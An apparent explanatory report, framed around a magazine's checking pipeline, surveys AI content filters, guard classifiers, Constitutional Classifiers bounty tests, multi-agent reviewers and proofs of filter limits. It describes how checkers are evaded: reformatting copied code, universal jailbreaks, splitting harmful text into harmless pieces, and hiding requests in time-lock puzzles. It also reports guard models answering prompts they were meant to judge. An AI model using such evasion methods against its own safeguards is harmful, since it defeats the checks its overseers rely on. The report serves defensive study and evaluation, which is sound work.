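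The block prevented the app from repeating the false claim under Hood's name, and it probably took little work to build. But it also prevented the app from saying that Hood was the whistleblower. It stopped harmless sentences about anyone else with one of the blocked names, and 404 Media noted that nobody could tell which David Mayer the filter was for. OpenAI may have judged that a few unusable names were acceptable if the block helped it avoid lawsuits. A magazine can't accept unusable names, because its articles are about named people.

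### Harmful text that does not match

Filters that look for copied text can miss copies with small changes. Ippolito and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant with an option to block suggestions when about 150 characters match public code. Copilot correctly stopped when the researchers typed the opening of a famous function from the video game Quake. When they put a comment mark in front of each line, it produced the whole function with comment marks. It also continued the function when they translated the variable names into French.

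The researchers then built a stricter filter. As the model generated text, the filter checked whether each next token would complete a sequence from the training data and, if so, made the model choose a different one. This prevented every exact copy of the stored sequences. The models still produced close copies, without being prompted to evade the filter, by changing punctuation or spacing, misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". The researchers also measured how much copying an exact filter would miss in ordinary, unfiltered output. They counted a text as a close copy if its overlap with the original scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, including close copies doubled the amount of copying they found. They chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may count too many or too few texts as copies.

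The models in these tests are old, but the weakness is in the filter, and newer models are better at rewording. Removing punctuation and treating "&" as "and" before matching would catch a few more cases, but the filter would still miss text in which every tenth word is replaced with a synonym.

Combining copy matching with automatic rewriting is risky. If the magazine's software rejects a copied paragraph and has a model revise it until it passes the filter, the easiest revision is a near copy. The log will then show a clean draft, although the paragraph may still infringe copyright, and a human editor will find the copying harder to spot. After a match, it is safer to have the model write the passage again from the reporter's notes, without seeing the copied version.

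### China's keyword library

Regulators ask for word lists despite these faults. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its appendix on safety assessment describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the provider updates at least once a week. The standard doesn't list the keywords, but it sets minimums for the 17 of its 31 risks that the library covers: 200 for each of eight risks to "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state or promoting violence, and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the provider decides how to fill most of the library.

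The 14 risks without a keyword quota include defamation, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. These are three of the magazine's four concerns, and judging them depends most on facts outside the text. The standard covers them with test questions and trained classifiers.

The test questions have quotas of their own:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
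| Questions that could draw out risky content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The third bank guards against the kind of over-blocking that Dodge and colleagues found. Its questions must cover sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, belief, gender and China's political system, so a model that refused whenever one of these came up would fail. The 90% mark, however, applies to the model's output before any other processing. A provider can't reach it by adding a keyword filter, and it doesn't measure how well such a filter works.

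The keyword library is specified with precise numbers but has limited legal force. Tech Jacks Solutions classes the standard as recommended, not mandatory, and the appendix containing the keyword library is marked "for Reference". The 2024 predecessor had the library in its main text, according to a translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET. The main text of the current standard still requires on-device services to review generated content with technologies such as keyword libraries. A standards seller listed the standard, officially numbered *GB/T 45654-2025*, as valid in March 2026. Providers have a practical reason to follow even the recommended parts, because the standard supports the registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

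### The guardrails on song lyrics

A US court order requires Anthropic to keep running its filters against reproducing song lyrics. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had trained its model Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. On 30 December 2024 the two sides agreed that Anthropic would maintain its existing "guardrails" against such output, and Judge Eumi Lee signed the agreement three days later.

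Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* describes Anthropic's guardrails as filters on responses. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they also apply to the input and output of future models. Anthropic may change them if the changes don't materially reduce their effectiveness. Under the agreement text reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the publishers can report in writing that the guardrails are failing, and Anthropic must then investigate and reply. Anthropic admitted no liability, and the agreement didn't resolve the dispute over training.

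It isn't clear from these accounts whether the guardrails match text, use a trained classifier or do both. The agreement sets a standard for their results, which covers lyrics reproduced "in whole or in part" as well as works derived from them. An exact-match filter alone would probably not meet that standard. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) alleges that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs in the case, along with mash-ups, "mangled" versions and new lyrics that compete with the originals. A filter that looks for copied text can catch the exact or nearly exact lyrics and some of the mash-ups and mangled versions, but it can't catch new lyrics because they have no original to match. The publishers' lawyer told the court that Claude received nearly 120,000 requests for such lyrics in six months, as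 The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on 'fair use' defence* reports.

The allegations provide little evidence of how well the guardrails work now, since the publishers also say that Anthropic added them only after the lawsuit began (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026).

Running the filters also created a legal risk. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the court let a claim over users' infringement go forward partly because the guardrails analysed prompts and outputs, so Anthropic could plausibly have learned of specific infringements from them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) notes that the publishers had asked to drop the claim, so the court may never decide whether that argument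 is right. A magazine that logs every match should still assume that a claimant's lawyer may read the log, and should act on the matches it records.

The main case is undecided. Judge Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling. *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at a further hearing on 30 October, the judge complained of not getting clear answers about which categories of output were at issue. The publishers' right to report failures lasts until the case ends.

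### Choosing a fixed rule

Before adding a rule, the magazine can test it by hand. An editor writes several harmless sentences that the rule would flag, then several harmful ones that it would pass. If the harmless sentences are easy to write, the rule may send drafts to a person but should not block them. If the harmful ones are easy to write, another checker has to read whatever the rule lets through. If both are easy, the rule doesn't solve the problem, and the magazine should leave it out.

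| Rule | Harmless text it flags | Harmful text it passes | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account number with valid check digits | A charity's donation account | A number spelled out in words | Block |
| Postcode | The company's head office | "The last house before the quarry gate" | Escalate |
| Ten-word match with another publication | A licensed reprint, a quotation from a judgment | A reworded paragraph | Escalate, and check for near copies separately |
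| List of accusing words | "A court cleared him of fraud" | "He always knew where the pension money went" | Leave out |
| The subject's name | The whole profile | An accusation against "the man who owns the quarry" | Leave out |

The filter should, however, block the name of a witness in the fraud trial if a court has forbidden the press to identify them. Printing the name would then break the order, even if the sentence were accurate. An editor would still have to look for other details that identify the witness, such as a job title and a home town.

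## Checking with trained classifiers

Unlike a word list, a guard model can learn from examples to recognise an implied accusation. But the magazine can no longer look up the rule behind a verdict, so it has to test the model to find its mistakes.

### From text to verdict

A guard model starts out as an ordinary language model. Its developer shows it thousands of texts labelled harmful or acceptable and adjusts it after each batch so that its scores move towards the labels. In the simplest design, the model computes a raw number *z* for each text and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

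score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A *z* of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12. For a harmful text, the training penalty is −ln(score), which is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.3 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes change the model most.

Suppose a classifier gives the passage about the businessperson's explosives factory a score of 0.62. The checker would flag it at a threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.8. Probably far fewer than 62% of the magazine's passages with that score are harmful, because harmful text usually makes up a much larger share of training sets than of what a magazine produces.

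A deployer can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms it will accept. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for a pair of checkers at Anthropic, one for requests and one for answers. They tried many combinations of the two thresholds on ordinary conversations and discarded those that caused too many refusals. For conversations of several turns, they allowed the checkers to raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point. From the remaining combinations, they chose the one that caught the most attacks. The magazine could do the same with a few thousand passages from back issues that its lawyers have already cleared.

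### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Some guard models learn a fixed set of categories in training. *AdaGuard* (2026) places Llama Guard and WildGuard in this group, along with older tools such as Perspective API. A deployer can switch off one of Llama Guard's categories, but *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that structural changes need retraining. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* nevertheless replaced Llama Guard 4's categories with Bluesky's through the software that runs the model.

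Other guard models are trained to apply whatever policy they receive with the text. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Shieldstral 1.0, from 2026, has only 3 billion. To apply the Bluesky policy with Shieldstral, the researchers called it once for each of the ten harm labels on every post, supplying the full policy each time. They applied the label with the highest score if that score was at least 0.5, and otherwise applied no label.

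*SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with three settings. The fast setting returns a label and a category at once. The slow setting works through the policy rule by rule, which suits cases that someone may later audit. The hybrid setting gives a quick verdict and continues only if the model is unsure. The developers had to train the quick and slow answers separately, because giving the quick answer first tended to bias the reasoning that followed.

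A model that accepts a policy may still not follow it. *LPG* (2026) reports that guard models that reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned about safety in training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found the same problem in image checkers, which often recognised risky content but didn't change their verdicts when the rules changed. The magazine can test for this by sending the same passage twice, once with a policy that forbids it and once with a policy that expressly allows it. If the verdict stays the same, the model is not using the policy.

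OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model was right about all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model, 43.6% for the smaller one, 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. A 20-billion-parameter model trained for the task therefore matched a much stronger general model. The measure is harsh, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would score about 47% if its errors were independent.

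OpenAI also warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks. The model's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy it received, so the magazine's lawyer shouldn't treat it as a record of how the model applied the policy. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power. For some of its recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of the total to safety reasoning.

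A supplied policy is easier for the magazine to start with, since an editor can change an entry and test it the same day. A trained classifier becomes worthwhile when the magazine has thousands of labelled passages and a rule that stays the same for years.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-tested example of a trained checker. They protect the Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language policy that lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

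Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for every category, both forbidden and permitted, instead of collecting real harmful conversations. They then translated and paraphrased these texts, reworked some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had another model invent new attacks. Harmless conversations written by contractors helped limit false alarms. The classifiers are Claude models fine-tuned on all of this material. When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and retrain, which is slower than editing a prompt but much faster than hiring people to label thousands of texts.

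The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. This matters for a chatbot because users see the text as it is written. The magazine can wait for a complete draft, so it doesn't need this feature.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets answers to almost all questions in a field. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, and they submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

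Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different set-ups:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training did little to stop these prompts, while the two classifiers together stopped about 96% of the remaining attacks. The success rate against an unprotected model was low because participants had often altered the questions to get past the checkers, so even that model often failed to give the forbidden information. A per-attempt rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker. At a success rate of 0.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

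The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues built a second version with smaller classifiers, more permitted categories and a narrower policy that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant.

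Anthropic put a version online for a week in February 2025. On the sixth and seventh days, four of the 339 participants got through all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which is help that a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have retrained them as attacks appeared.

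In the earlier test, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged each answer. Any checker could have a similar fault, so the magazine should test whether a blocked draft stays blocked, as well as whether the model gives the right verdict.

### The 2026 version

Attackers had got past the first system partly because it checked requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless when read without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This supports showing the checker both texts, as Llama Guard does, over hiding the request, as AutoDefense does, at least for this kind of harm.

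The researchers compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run.

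A cascade reduces the cost. In a cascade, a cheap checker reads everything and escalates suspicious cases to a more accurate and more expensive one. If *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ the cost of the second and *e* the share of traffic escalated, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the initial checker used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second checker on everything. The initial checker accounted for more than three quarters of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce its compute.

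Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first-stage checker with a linear probe. While Claude writes, it produces millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, which the software normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, they estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter checker, so the probe adds almost no computation. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the new cascade uses on average about 0.055 times the computation needed to run the second-stage checker on all traffic, an eighth of what the first cascade used.

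Two changes in training made the probe accurate enough. A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake in a long answer, so the researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens during training. This kept one odd token from triggering a flag. They also changed the training for answers that begin innocently and become harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to give high scores to the innocent opening, because the whole answer is labelled "harmful". The new method gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the opening can still get a low score.

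When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines 55% of the probe's raw score with 45% of the second classifier's. This works better than combining two external classifiers because the probe tends to make different mistakes from an external classifier. But a deployer can only build a probe if it has access to the generator's activations. A magazine that rents a model through an API can't build one, although it could with an open-weight model on its own servers.

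Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Cost of checking (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

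Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares 0.05% for the new system with 0.38% for the old one. The 0.38% is the uncertain increase from the 5,000 conversations in 2025, while the 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic in which the new system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. In the 2026 comparison, the old design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop closer to a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

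Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. If the final system were no better than the old design, testers would have found about 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the final system is better. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

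Attacks that get past the checker can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore receive bad instructions, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

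### Precision when harm is rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but most flags may still be wrong. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its checker has a recall of 95%. The table treats the two refusal rates that Anthropic compares as false-alarm rates:

| | False alarms at 0.38% | False alarms at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
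| Harmful exchanges missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 3,800 | 500 |
| Precision | 2.4% | 16% |

At the lower rate, a reviewer would read about six flagged exchanges for each harmful one, compared with 41 at the higher rate, which might make human review affordable. But five out of six flagged users would have done nothing wrong, so a flag would be poor grounds for closing an account. For half the flags to be correct, the service would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless exchanges.

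Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the flag does. If it only blocks the flagged answer, the service interrupts one harmless exchange in 2,000 and prevents 95 dangerous answers. That is easy to justify for weapons but would be harder to justify for mild insults.

If the first checker in a cascade escalates 5.5% of the million exchanges, the second receives 55,000, of which at most 100 are harmful. To keep false alarms to 500, the second must clear more than 99% of the harmless ones, which are harder than average to classify because the first checker has already flagged them. In a simple cascade, the first checker also limits recall, because the second receives only what the first escalates. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the cascade catches 95%.

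For this reason the first checker should have a low threshold. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out anything on the subject and Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. At the magazine, a cheap classifier could pick out every passage that says something unfavourable about a named person, and a more expensive checker could compare only those passages with the source file.

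### How guard models handle new prompts

Published test scores may not predict how well a guard model will perform on text its developer hasn't seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models, including versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones.

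All the models scored lower on the new prompts, but accuracy exaggerates the problem for some of them. The public set had about 500 harmless prompts, which most models find easy, and the new set had only ten. A fairer comparison uses recall, which can be worked out from Young's totals. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts:

| Model | Recall on public prompts | Recall on new prompts |
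|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest models lost about half of their recall or more. The two weakest in the table lost little or none, although Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points. Young recommends putting the ability to handle new prompts ahead of overall accuracy. But a small drop in recall does not by itself make a model good, because Llama Guard 3 was consistent in missing nearly four fifths of harmful prompts in both sets.

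The strong models may have done worse because they had learned the public collections during training, or because the new prompts are harder. Most of the public prompts are openly harmful, while many of the new ones place a request in a plausible professional setting. Some are arguably harmless. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into revealing secrets), and a guard model could reasonably let that through. Young acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause, and that scores on the new set have a margin of error of about eight points. The test also used requests, so it is weaker evidence of how well these models would check finished drafts.

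Even so, a buyer shouldn't rely on a score from a public test set. The magazine's lawyers could write 100 or 200 passages of their own, half of them acceptable, and keep them from the vendor. The acceptable half matters because a checker that flagged every prompt would have scored 93% on Young's new set.

Young also found that two of the models sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of those answers contained material the models should have blocked. The magazine's software should accept only the exact verdicts it expects, treat any other output as a flag, and never pass the checker's raw output to a reader.

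### Why narrow classifiers do better

Anthropic's classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks in the company's automated tests, while the best general guard model in Young's test missed most of the new harmful prompts. The tests are too different to compare directly. Anthropic tested its own product, trained its classifiers from larger models, and had far more money. Sharma and colleagues found that bigger classifiers and more training data improved robustness, so some of the gap probably comes from resources. A narrow policy probably helps too.

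The line between harmful and legitimate text is easier to define for a narrow subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier that also learns from a constitution, points out that a category such as violence or self-harm includes both kinds of text. For each kind of harm, HaloGuard's constitution therefore also lists contexts to protect, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. Doing this well takes a lot of work for one subject and far more for thirty.

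False alarms also do less harm when the subject seldom comes up. Most Claude users never ask about anything related to chemical weapons, so a strict checker rarely affects them. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the wider policy on all four kinds of weapon, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%, several times the increase for chemical weapons alone. False alarms mainly affect people whose work is close to the prohibited subjects, and refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

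If a classifier covers only a narrow range of harms, attackers can test it thoroughly, and the developer can then retrain it on what they find. Thousands of hours of testing on ten questions will expose most of the easy ways to get past the classifier, whereas the same hours spread over every kind of harm would leave most kinds barely tested.

A checker's misses also matter less for weapons than for most subjects, because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. With defamation, by contrast, a single missed sentence can lead to a claim.

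A narrow classifier would therefore work well for dangerous instructions, one of the magazine's four concerns, because they are rare in magazine copy and a checker can usually recognise them from the text alone. The same method could produce training data for defamation. A language model would use entry D1 to write hundreds of accusations, some backed by the evidence given for them and some that go beyond it. Each example would need its own invented source file, or the classifier would learn only to flag accusations in general.

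### What no filter can guarantee

More training can't remove every failure. Computer scientists have proved that some limits apply to any checker of this kind, although the proofs rest on assumptions that matter in practice.

A checker can miss harm that is spread over several pieces, each harmless on its own. For example, the press may not identify the witness in the fraud trial. In March, the magazine reports that the witness worked in the accounts office. In April, another writer names the witness's home village, and in May a caption gives the witness's age. The checker passes each piece, but a neighbour who reads all three knows who the witness is.

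*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case. A harmful text *w* consists of pieces *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that determines how they fit together, so that *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ). If every piece is permissible and the checker sees only one at a time, it has no grounds to stop any of them. To assemble the text, the reader must already know the structure, and the danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to find and easy to combine. A model that may output single letters could in theory help someone spell out any forbidden text, but only a person who already had the text would know which letters to ask for.

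Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a set of answers gives away. They compare how strongly someone believes the forbidden answer before and after reading:

leakage = *p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) / *p*(before)).

If the neighbour at first suspects four people equally and ends up 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.25), or about 1.15. If the neighbour's belief rises by the same factor from 0.1% to 0.36%, the leakage is only about 0.005, because the neighbour still doesn't know. The paper proves that any system that guarantees a limit on leakage must become less useful to honest users as well. A system can provide the guarantee by withholding answers at random, more often when the possible leak is larger. The guarantee covers only a limited number of questions, and to apply it the magazine would have to estimate what its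 readers already know.

A different limit comes from the fact that a checker usually has less computing power than the model it checks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that such a filter can't always tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. One example is to compute

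*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut. Anyone else has to square a number *t* times in sequence, and adding more computers doesn't help. In the proof, the harmful part of a request stays hidden until someone solves a puzzle of this kind. The model has time to solve it and the filter doesn't, so to the filter the request looks like any harmless one.

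The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the model has been built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them, as when an attacker took more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering. But the theorem shows only that some models defeat every fast filter, and it gives no estimate of how often a filter will fail on the models people use.

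Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read outputs, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the generator. They assume that neither the filter nor the generator can find out what counts as harm, because harm depends on what happens in the world afterwards. Where harm is easy to see in the text, as with a home address, an output filter is easy to build. The result is more relevant to a business plan whose cost savings exclude certain groups of clients in a way that isn't obvious, or to an accusation that nobody at the magazine can verify.

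These proofs don't cover checkers that use the model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probes, though probes may still be vulnerable to attack. The result about requests doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the generator, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted generator at all. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by limiting who may use a system and monitoring what each user does over time. The magazine can apply the same idea to its own articles by listing every detail it has printed about the witness and sending that list to the checker with each new draft.

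## Checking with one or several reviewing agents

The magazine could give the whole review to one agent or split it among several with different roles, as a newsroom does with an editor, a fact-checker and a lawyer. In the tests so far, a single agent that reasons step by step provides most of the benefit. Adding more agents often doesn't reduce the number of errors the checker makes, only changes which ones it makes.

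### AutoDefense

AutoDefense, the 2024 system that hides the user's request from its checker, divides the review into three steps. An intention analyser describes what the answer seems meant to achieve. A prompt analyser infers which questions could have produced it. A judge reads both analyses and decides whether the user receives the answer or a refusal.

Inferring the question helps because a jailbreak usually surrounds a harmful request with distracting instructions. The prompt analyser works only from the answer, so it tends to recover the request without those instructions. If the profile of the businessperson explained the explosives process in too much detail, the prompt analyser might infer the question "How can I make this explosive at home?", even though the editor had asked only for a life story. A model with safety training would identify that question as harmful at once.

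Zeng and colleagues also built a version in which one agent works through all three steps in a single prompt. They tested both versions on 1,950 answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 gave to harmful questions. The reviewer was LLaMA-2-13B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No checker | 55.74% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53.79% |
| Self Defense (one model judges the answer without the three steps) | 43.64% |
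| Llama Guard, reading request and answer | 21.28% |
| One reviewing agent | 9.44% |
| Three reviewing agents | 7.95% |

One agent cut the attack success rate by 46.3 percentage points and three agents cut it by 47.8, so a single agent achieved about 97% of the reduction. Using three agents instead of one prevented about 29 more harmful answers out of 1,950. Self Defense also used a single model but stopped far fewer attacks, a difference Zeng and colleagues attribute to their own method's step-by-step analysis. The order of reasoning therefore seems to matter much more than the number of agents.

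The researchers repeated the comparison with nine different models as reviewers. Four of them show the range of results:

| Reviewing model | Attacks that succeed: one agent | Attacks that succeed: three agents | False alarms: one agent | False alarms: three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
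| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |

With five of the nine models, three agents let through more harmful answers than one did but raised fewer false alarms. With LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-70B, they let through fewer but raised more false alarms. Only LLaMA-2-13B, the model behind the headline result, and Vicuna-33B improved on both measures. For most models, then, adding agents worked like moving the threshold for flagging an answer, which a deployer can do with less computation by editing the prompt.

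Adding a different type of checker had a clearer effect. Llama Guard was added to the three LLaMA-2-7B agents and checked the answer together with the questions that the prompt analyser had inferred. False alarms fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, but the attack success rate rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. A single LLaMA-2-7B agent let through about as many attacks (10.87%) as this combination but produced two and a half times as many false alarms.

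### The Luxembourg replication

Wit and Pang (2025) of the University of Luxembourg repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5 as both generator and reviewer. They tested the original jailbreak and two others, BetterDan and JB, and collected 390 answers for each. They used the newer GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were actually harmful.

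Their terms are easy to misread. Wit and Pang label ethical answers "positive", so their "false negatives" are acceptable answers that the checker blocked, and their "false positives" are misses. They write in their abstract that several agents improve resistance to jailbreaks, "especially by reducing false negatives". Most readers would take this to mean fewer misses, but the raw counts show more:

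| Jailbreak | Agents | Harmful answers let through | Acceptable answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 of 190 | 27 of 200 |
| Original | 2 | 36 of 190 | 7 of 200 |
| Original | 3 | 41 of 190 | 2 of 200 |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 | 200 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 2 | 29 of 116 | 26 of 274 |
| BetterDan | 3 | 31 of 116 | 3 of 274 |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 | 110 of 175 |
| JB | 2 | 82 of 215 | 40 of 175 |
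| JB | 3 | 139 of 215 | 19 of 175 |

Every added agent made the checker more permissive. On the JB answers, the share of harmful text that got through rose from 2.8% to 64.7%, while the share of acceptable text that the checker blocked fell from 62.9% to 10.9%. The change was arguably worth it on the BetterDan answers, because total errors fell from 205 to 34 and a checker that blocks 73% of acceptable text is useless. Total errors rose on the other two sets.

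Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task may cause the agents to lose sight of the whole text, and some of their examples support this. Many of the JB answers contained both a refusal and a harmful passage, and the agents sometimes approved the whole answer because of the refusal. An analyser's favourable description may also sway the judge. In one case, the three-agent system approved a list of programming languages used for malware after the intention analyser had called the answer factual. A reviewer at the magazine could make a similar mistake if a draft follows an accusation with "he has always denied wrongdoing". It might treat the passage as safe because of the denial, although the denial does nothing to support the accusation.

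The exact figures are not a reliable guide, because GPT-3.5 is far behind current models and some of GPT-4.1's labels are doubtful. For example, it classed a list of pornography sites as acceptable and the malware answer as harmful. The single agent also had a simpler prompt without the three steps, so the number of agents was not the only difference. But in the original AutoDefense tests, where the single agent did follow the steps, GPT-3.5 also missed more with three agents than with one, so the direction of the effect is probably real for that model.

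### Tiered Agentic Oversight

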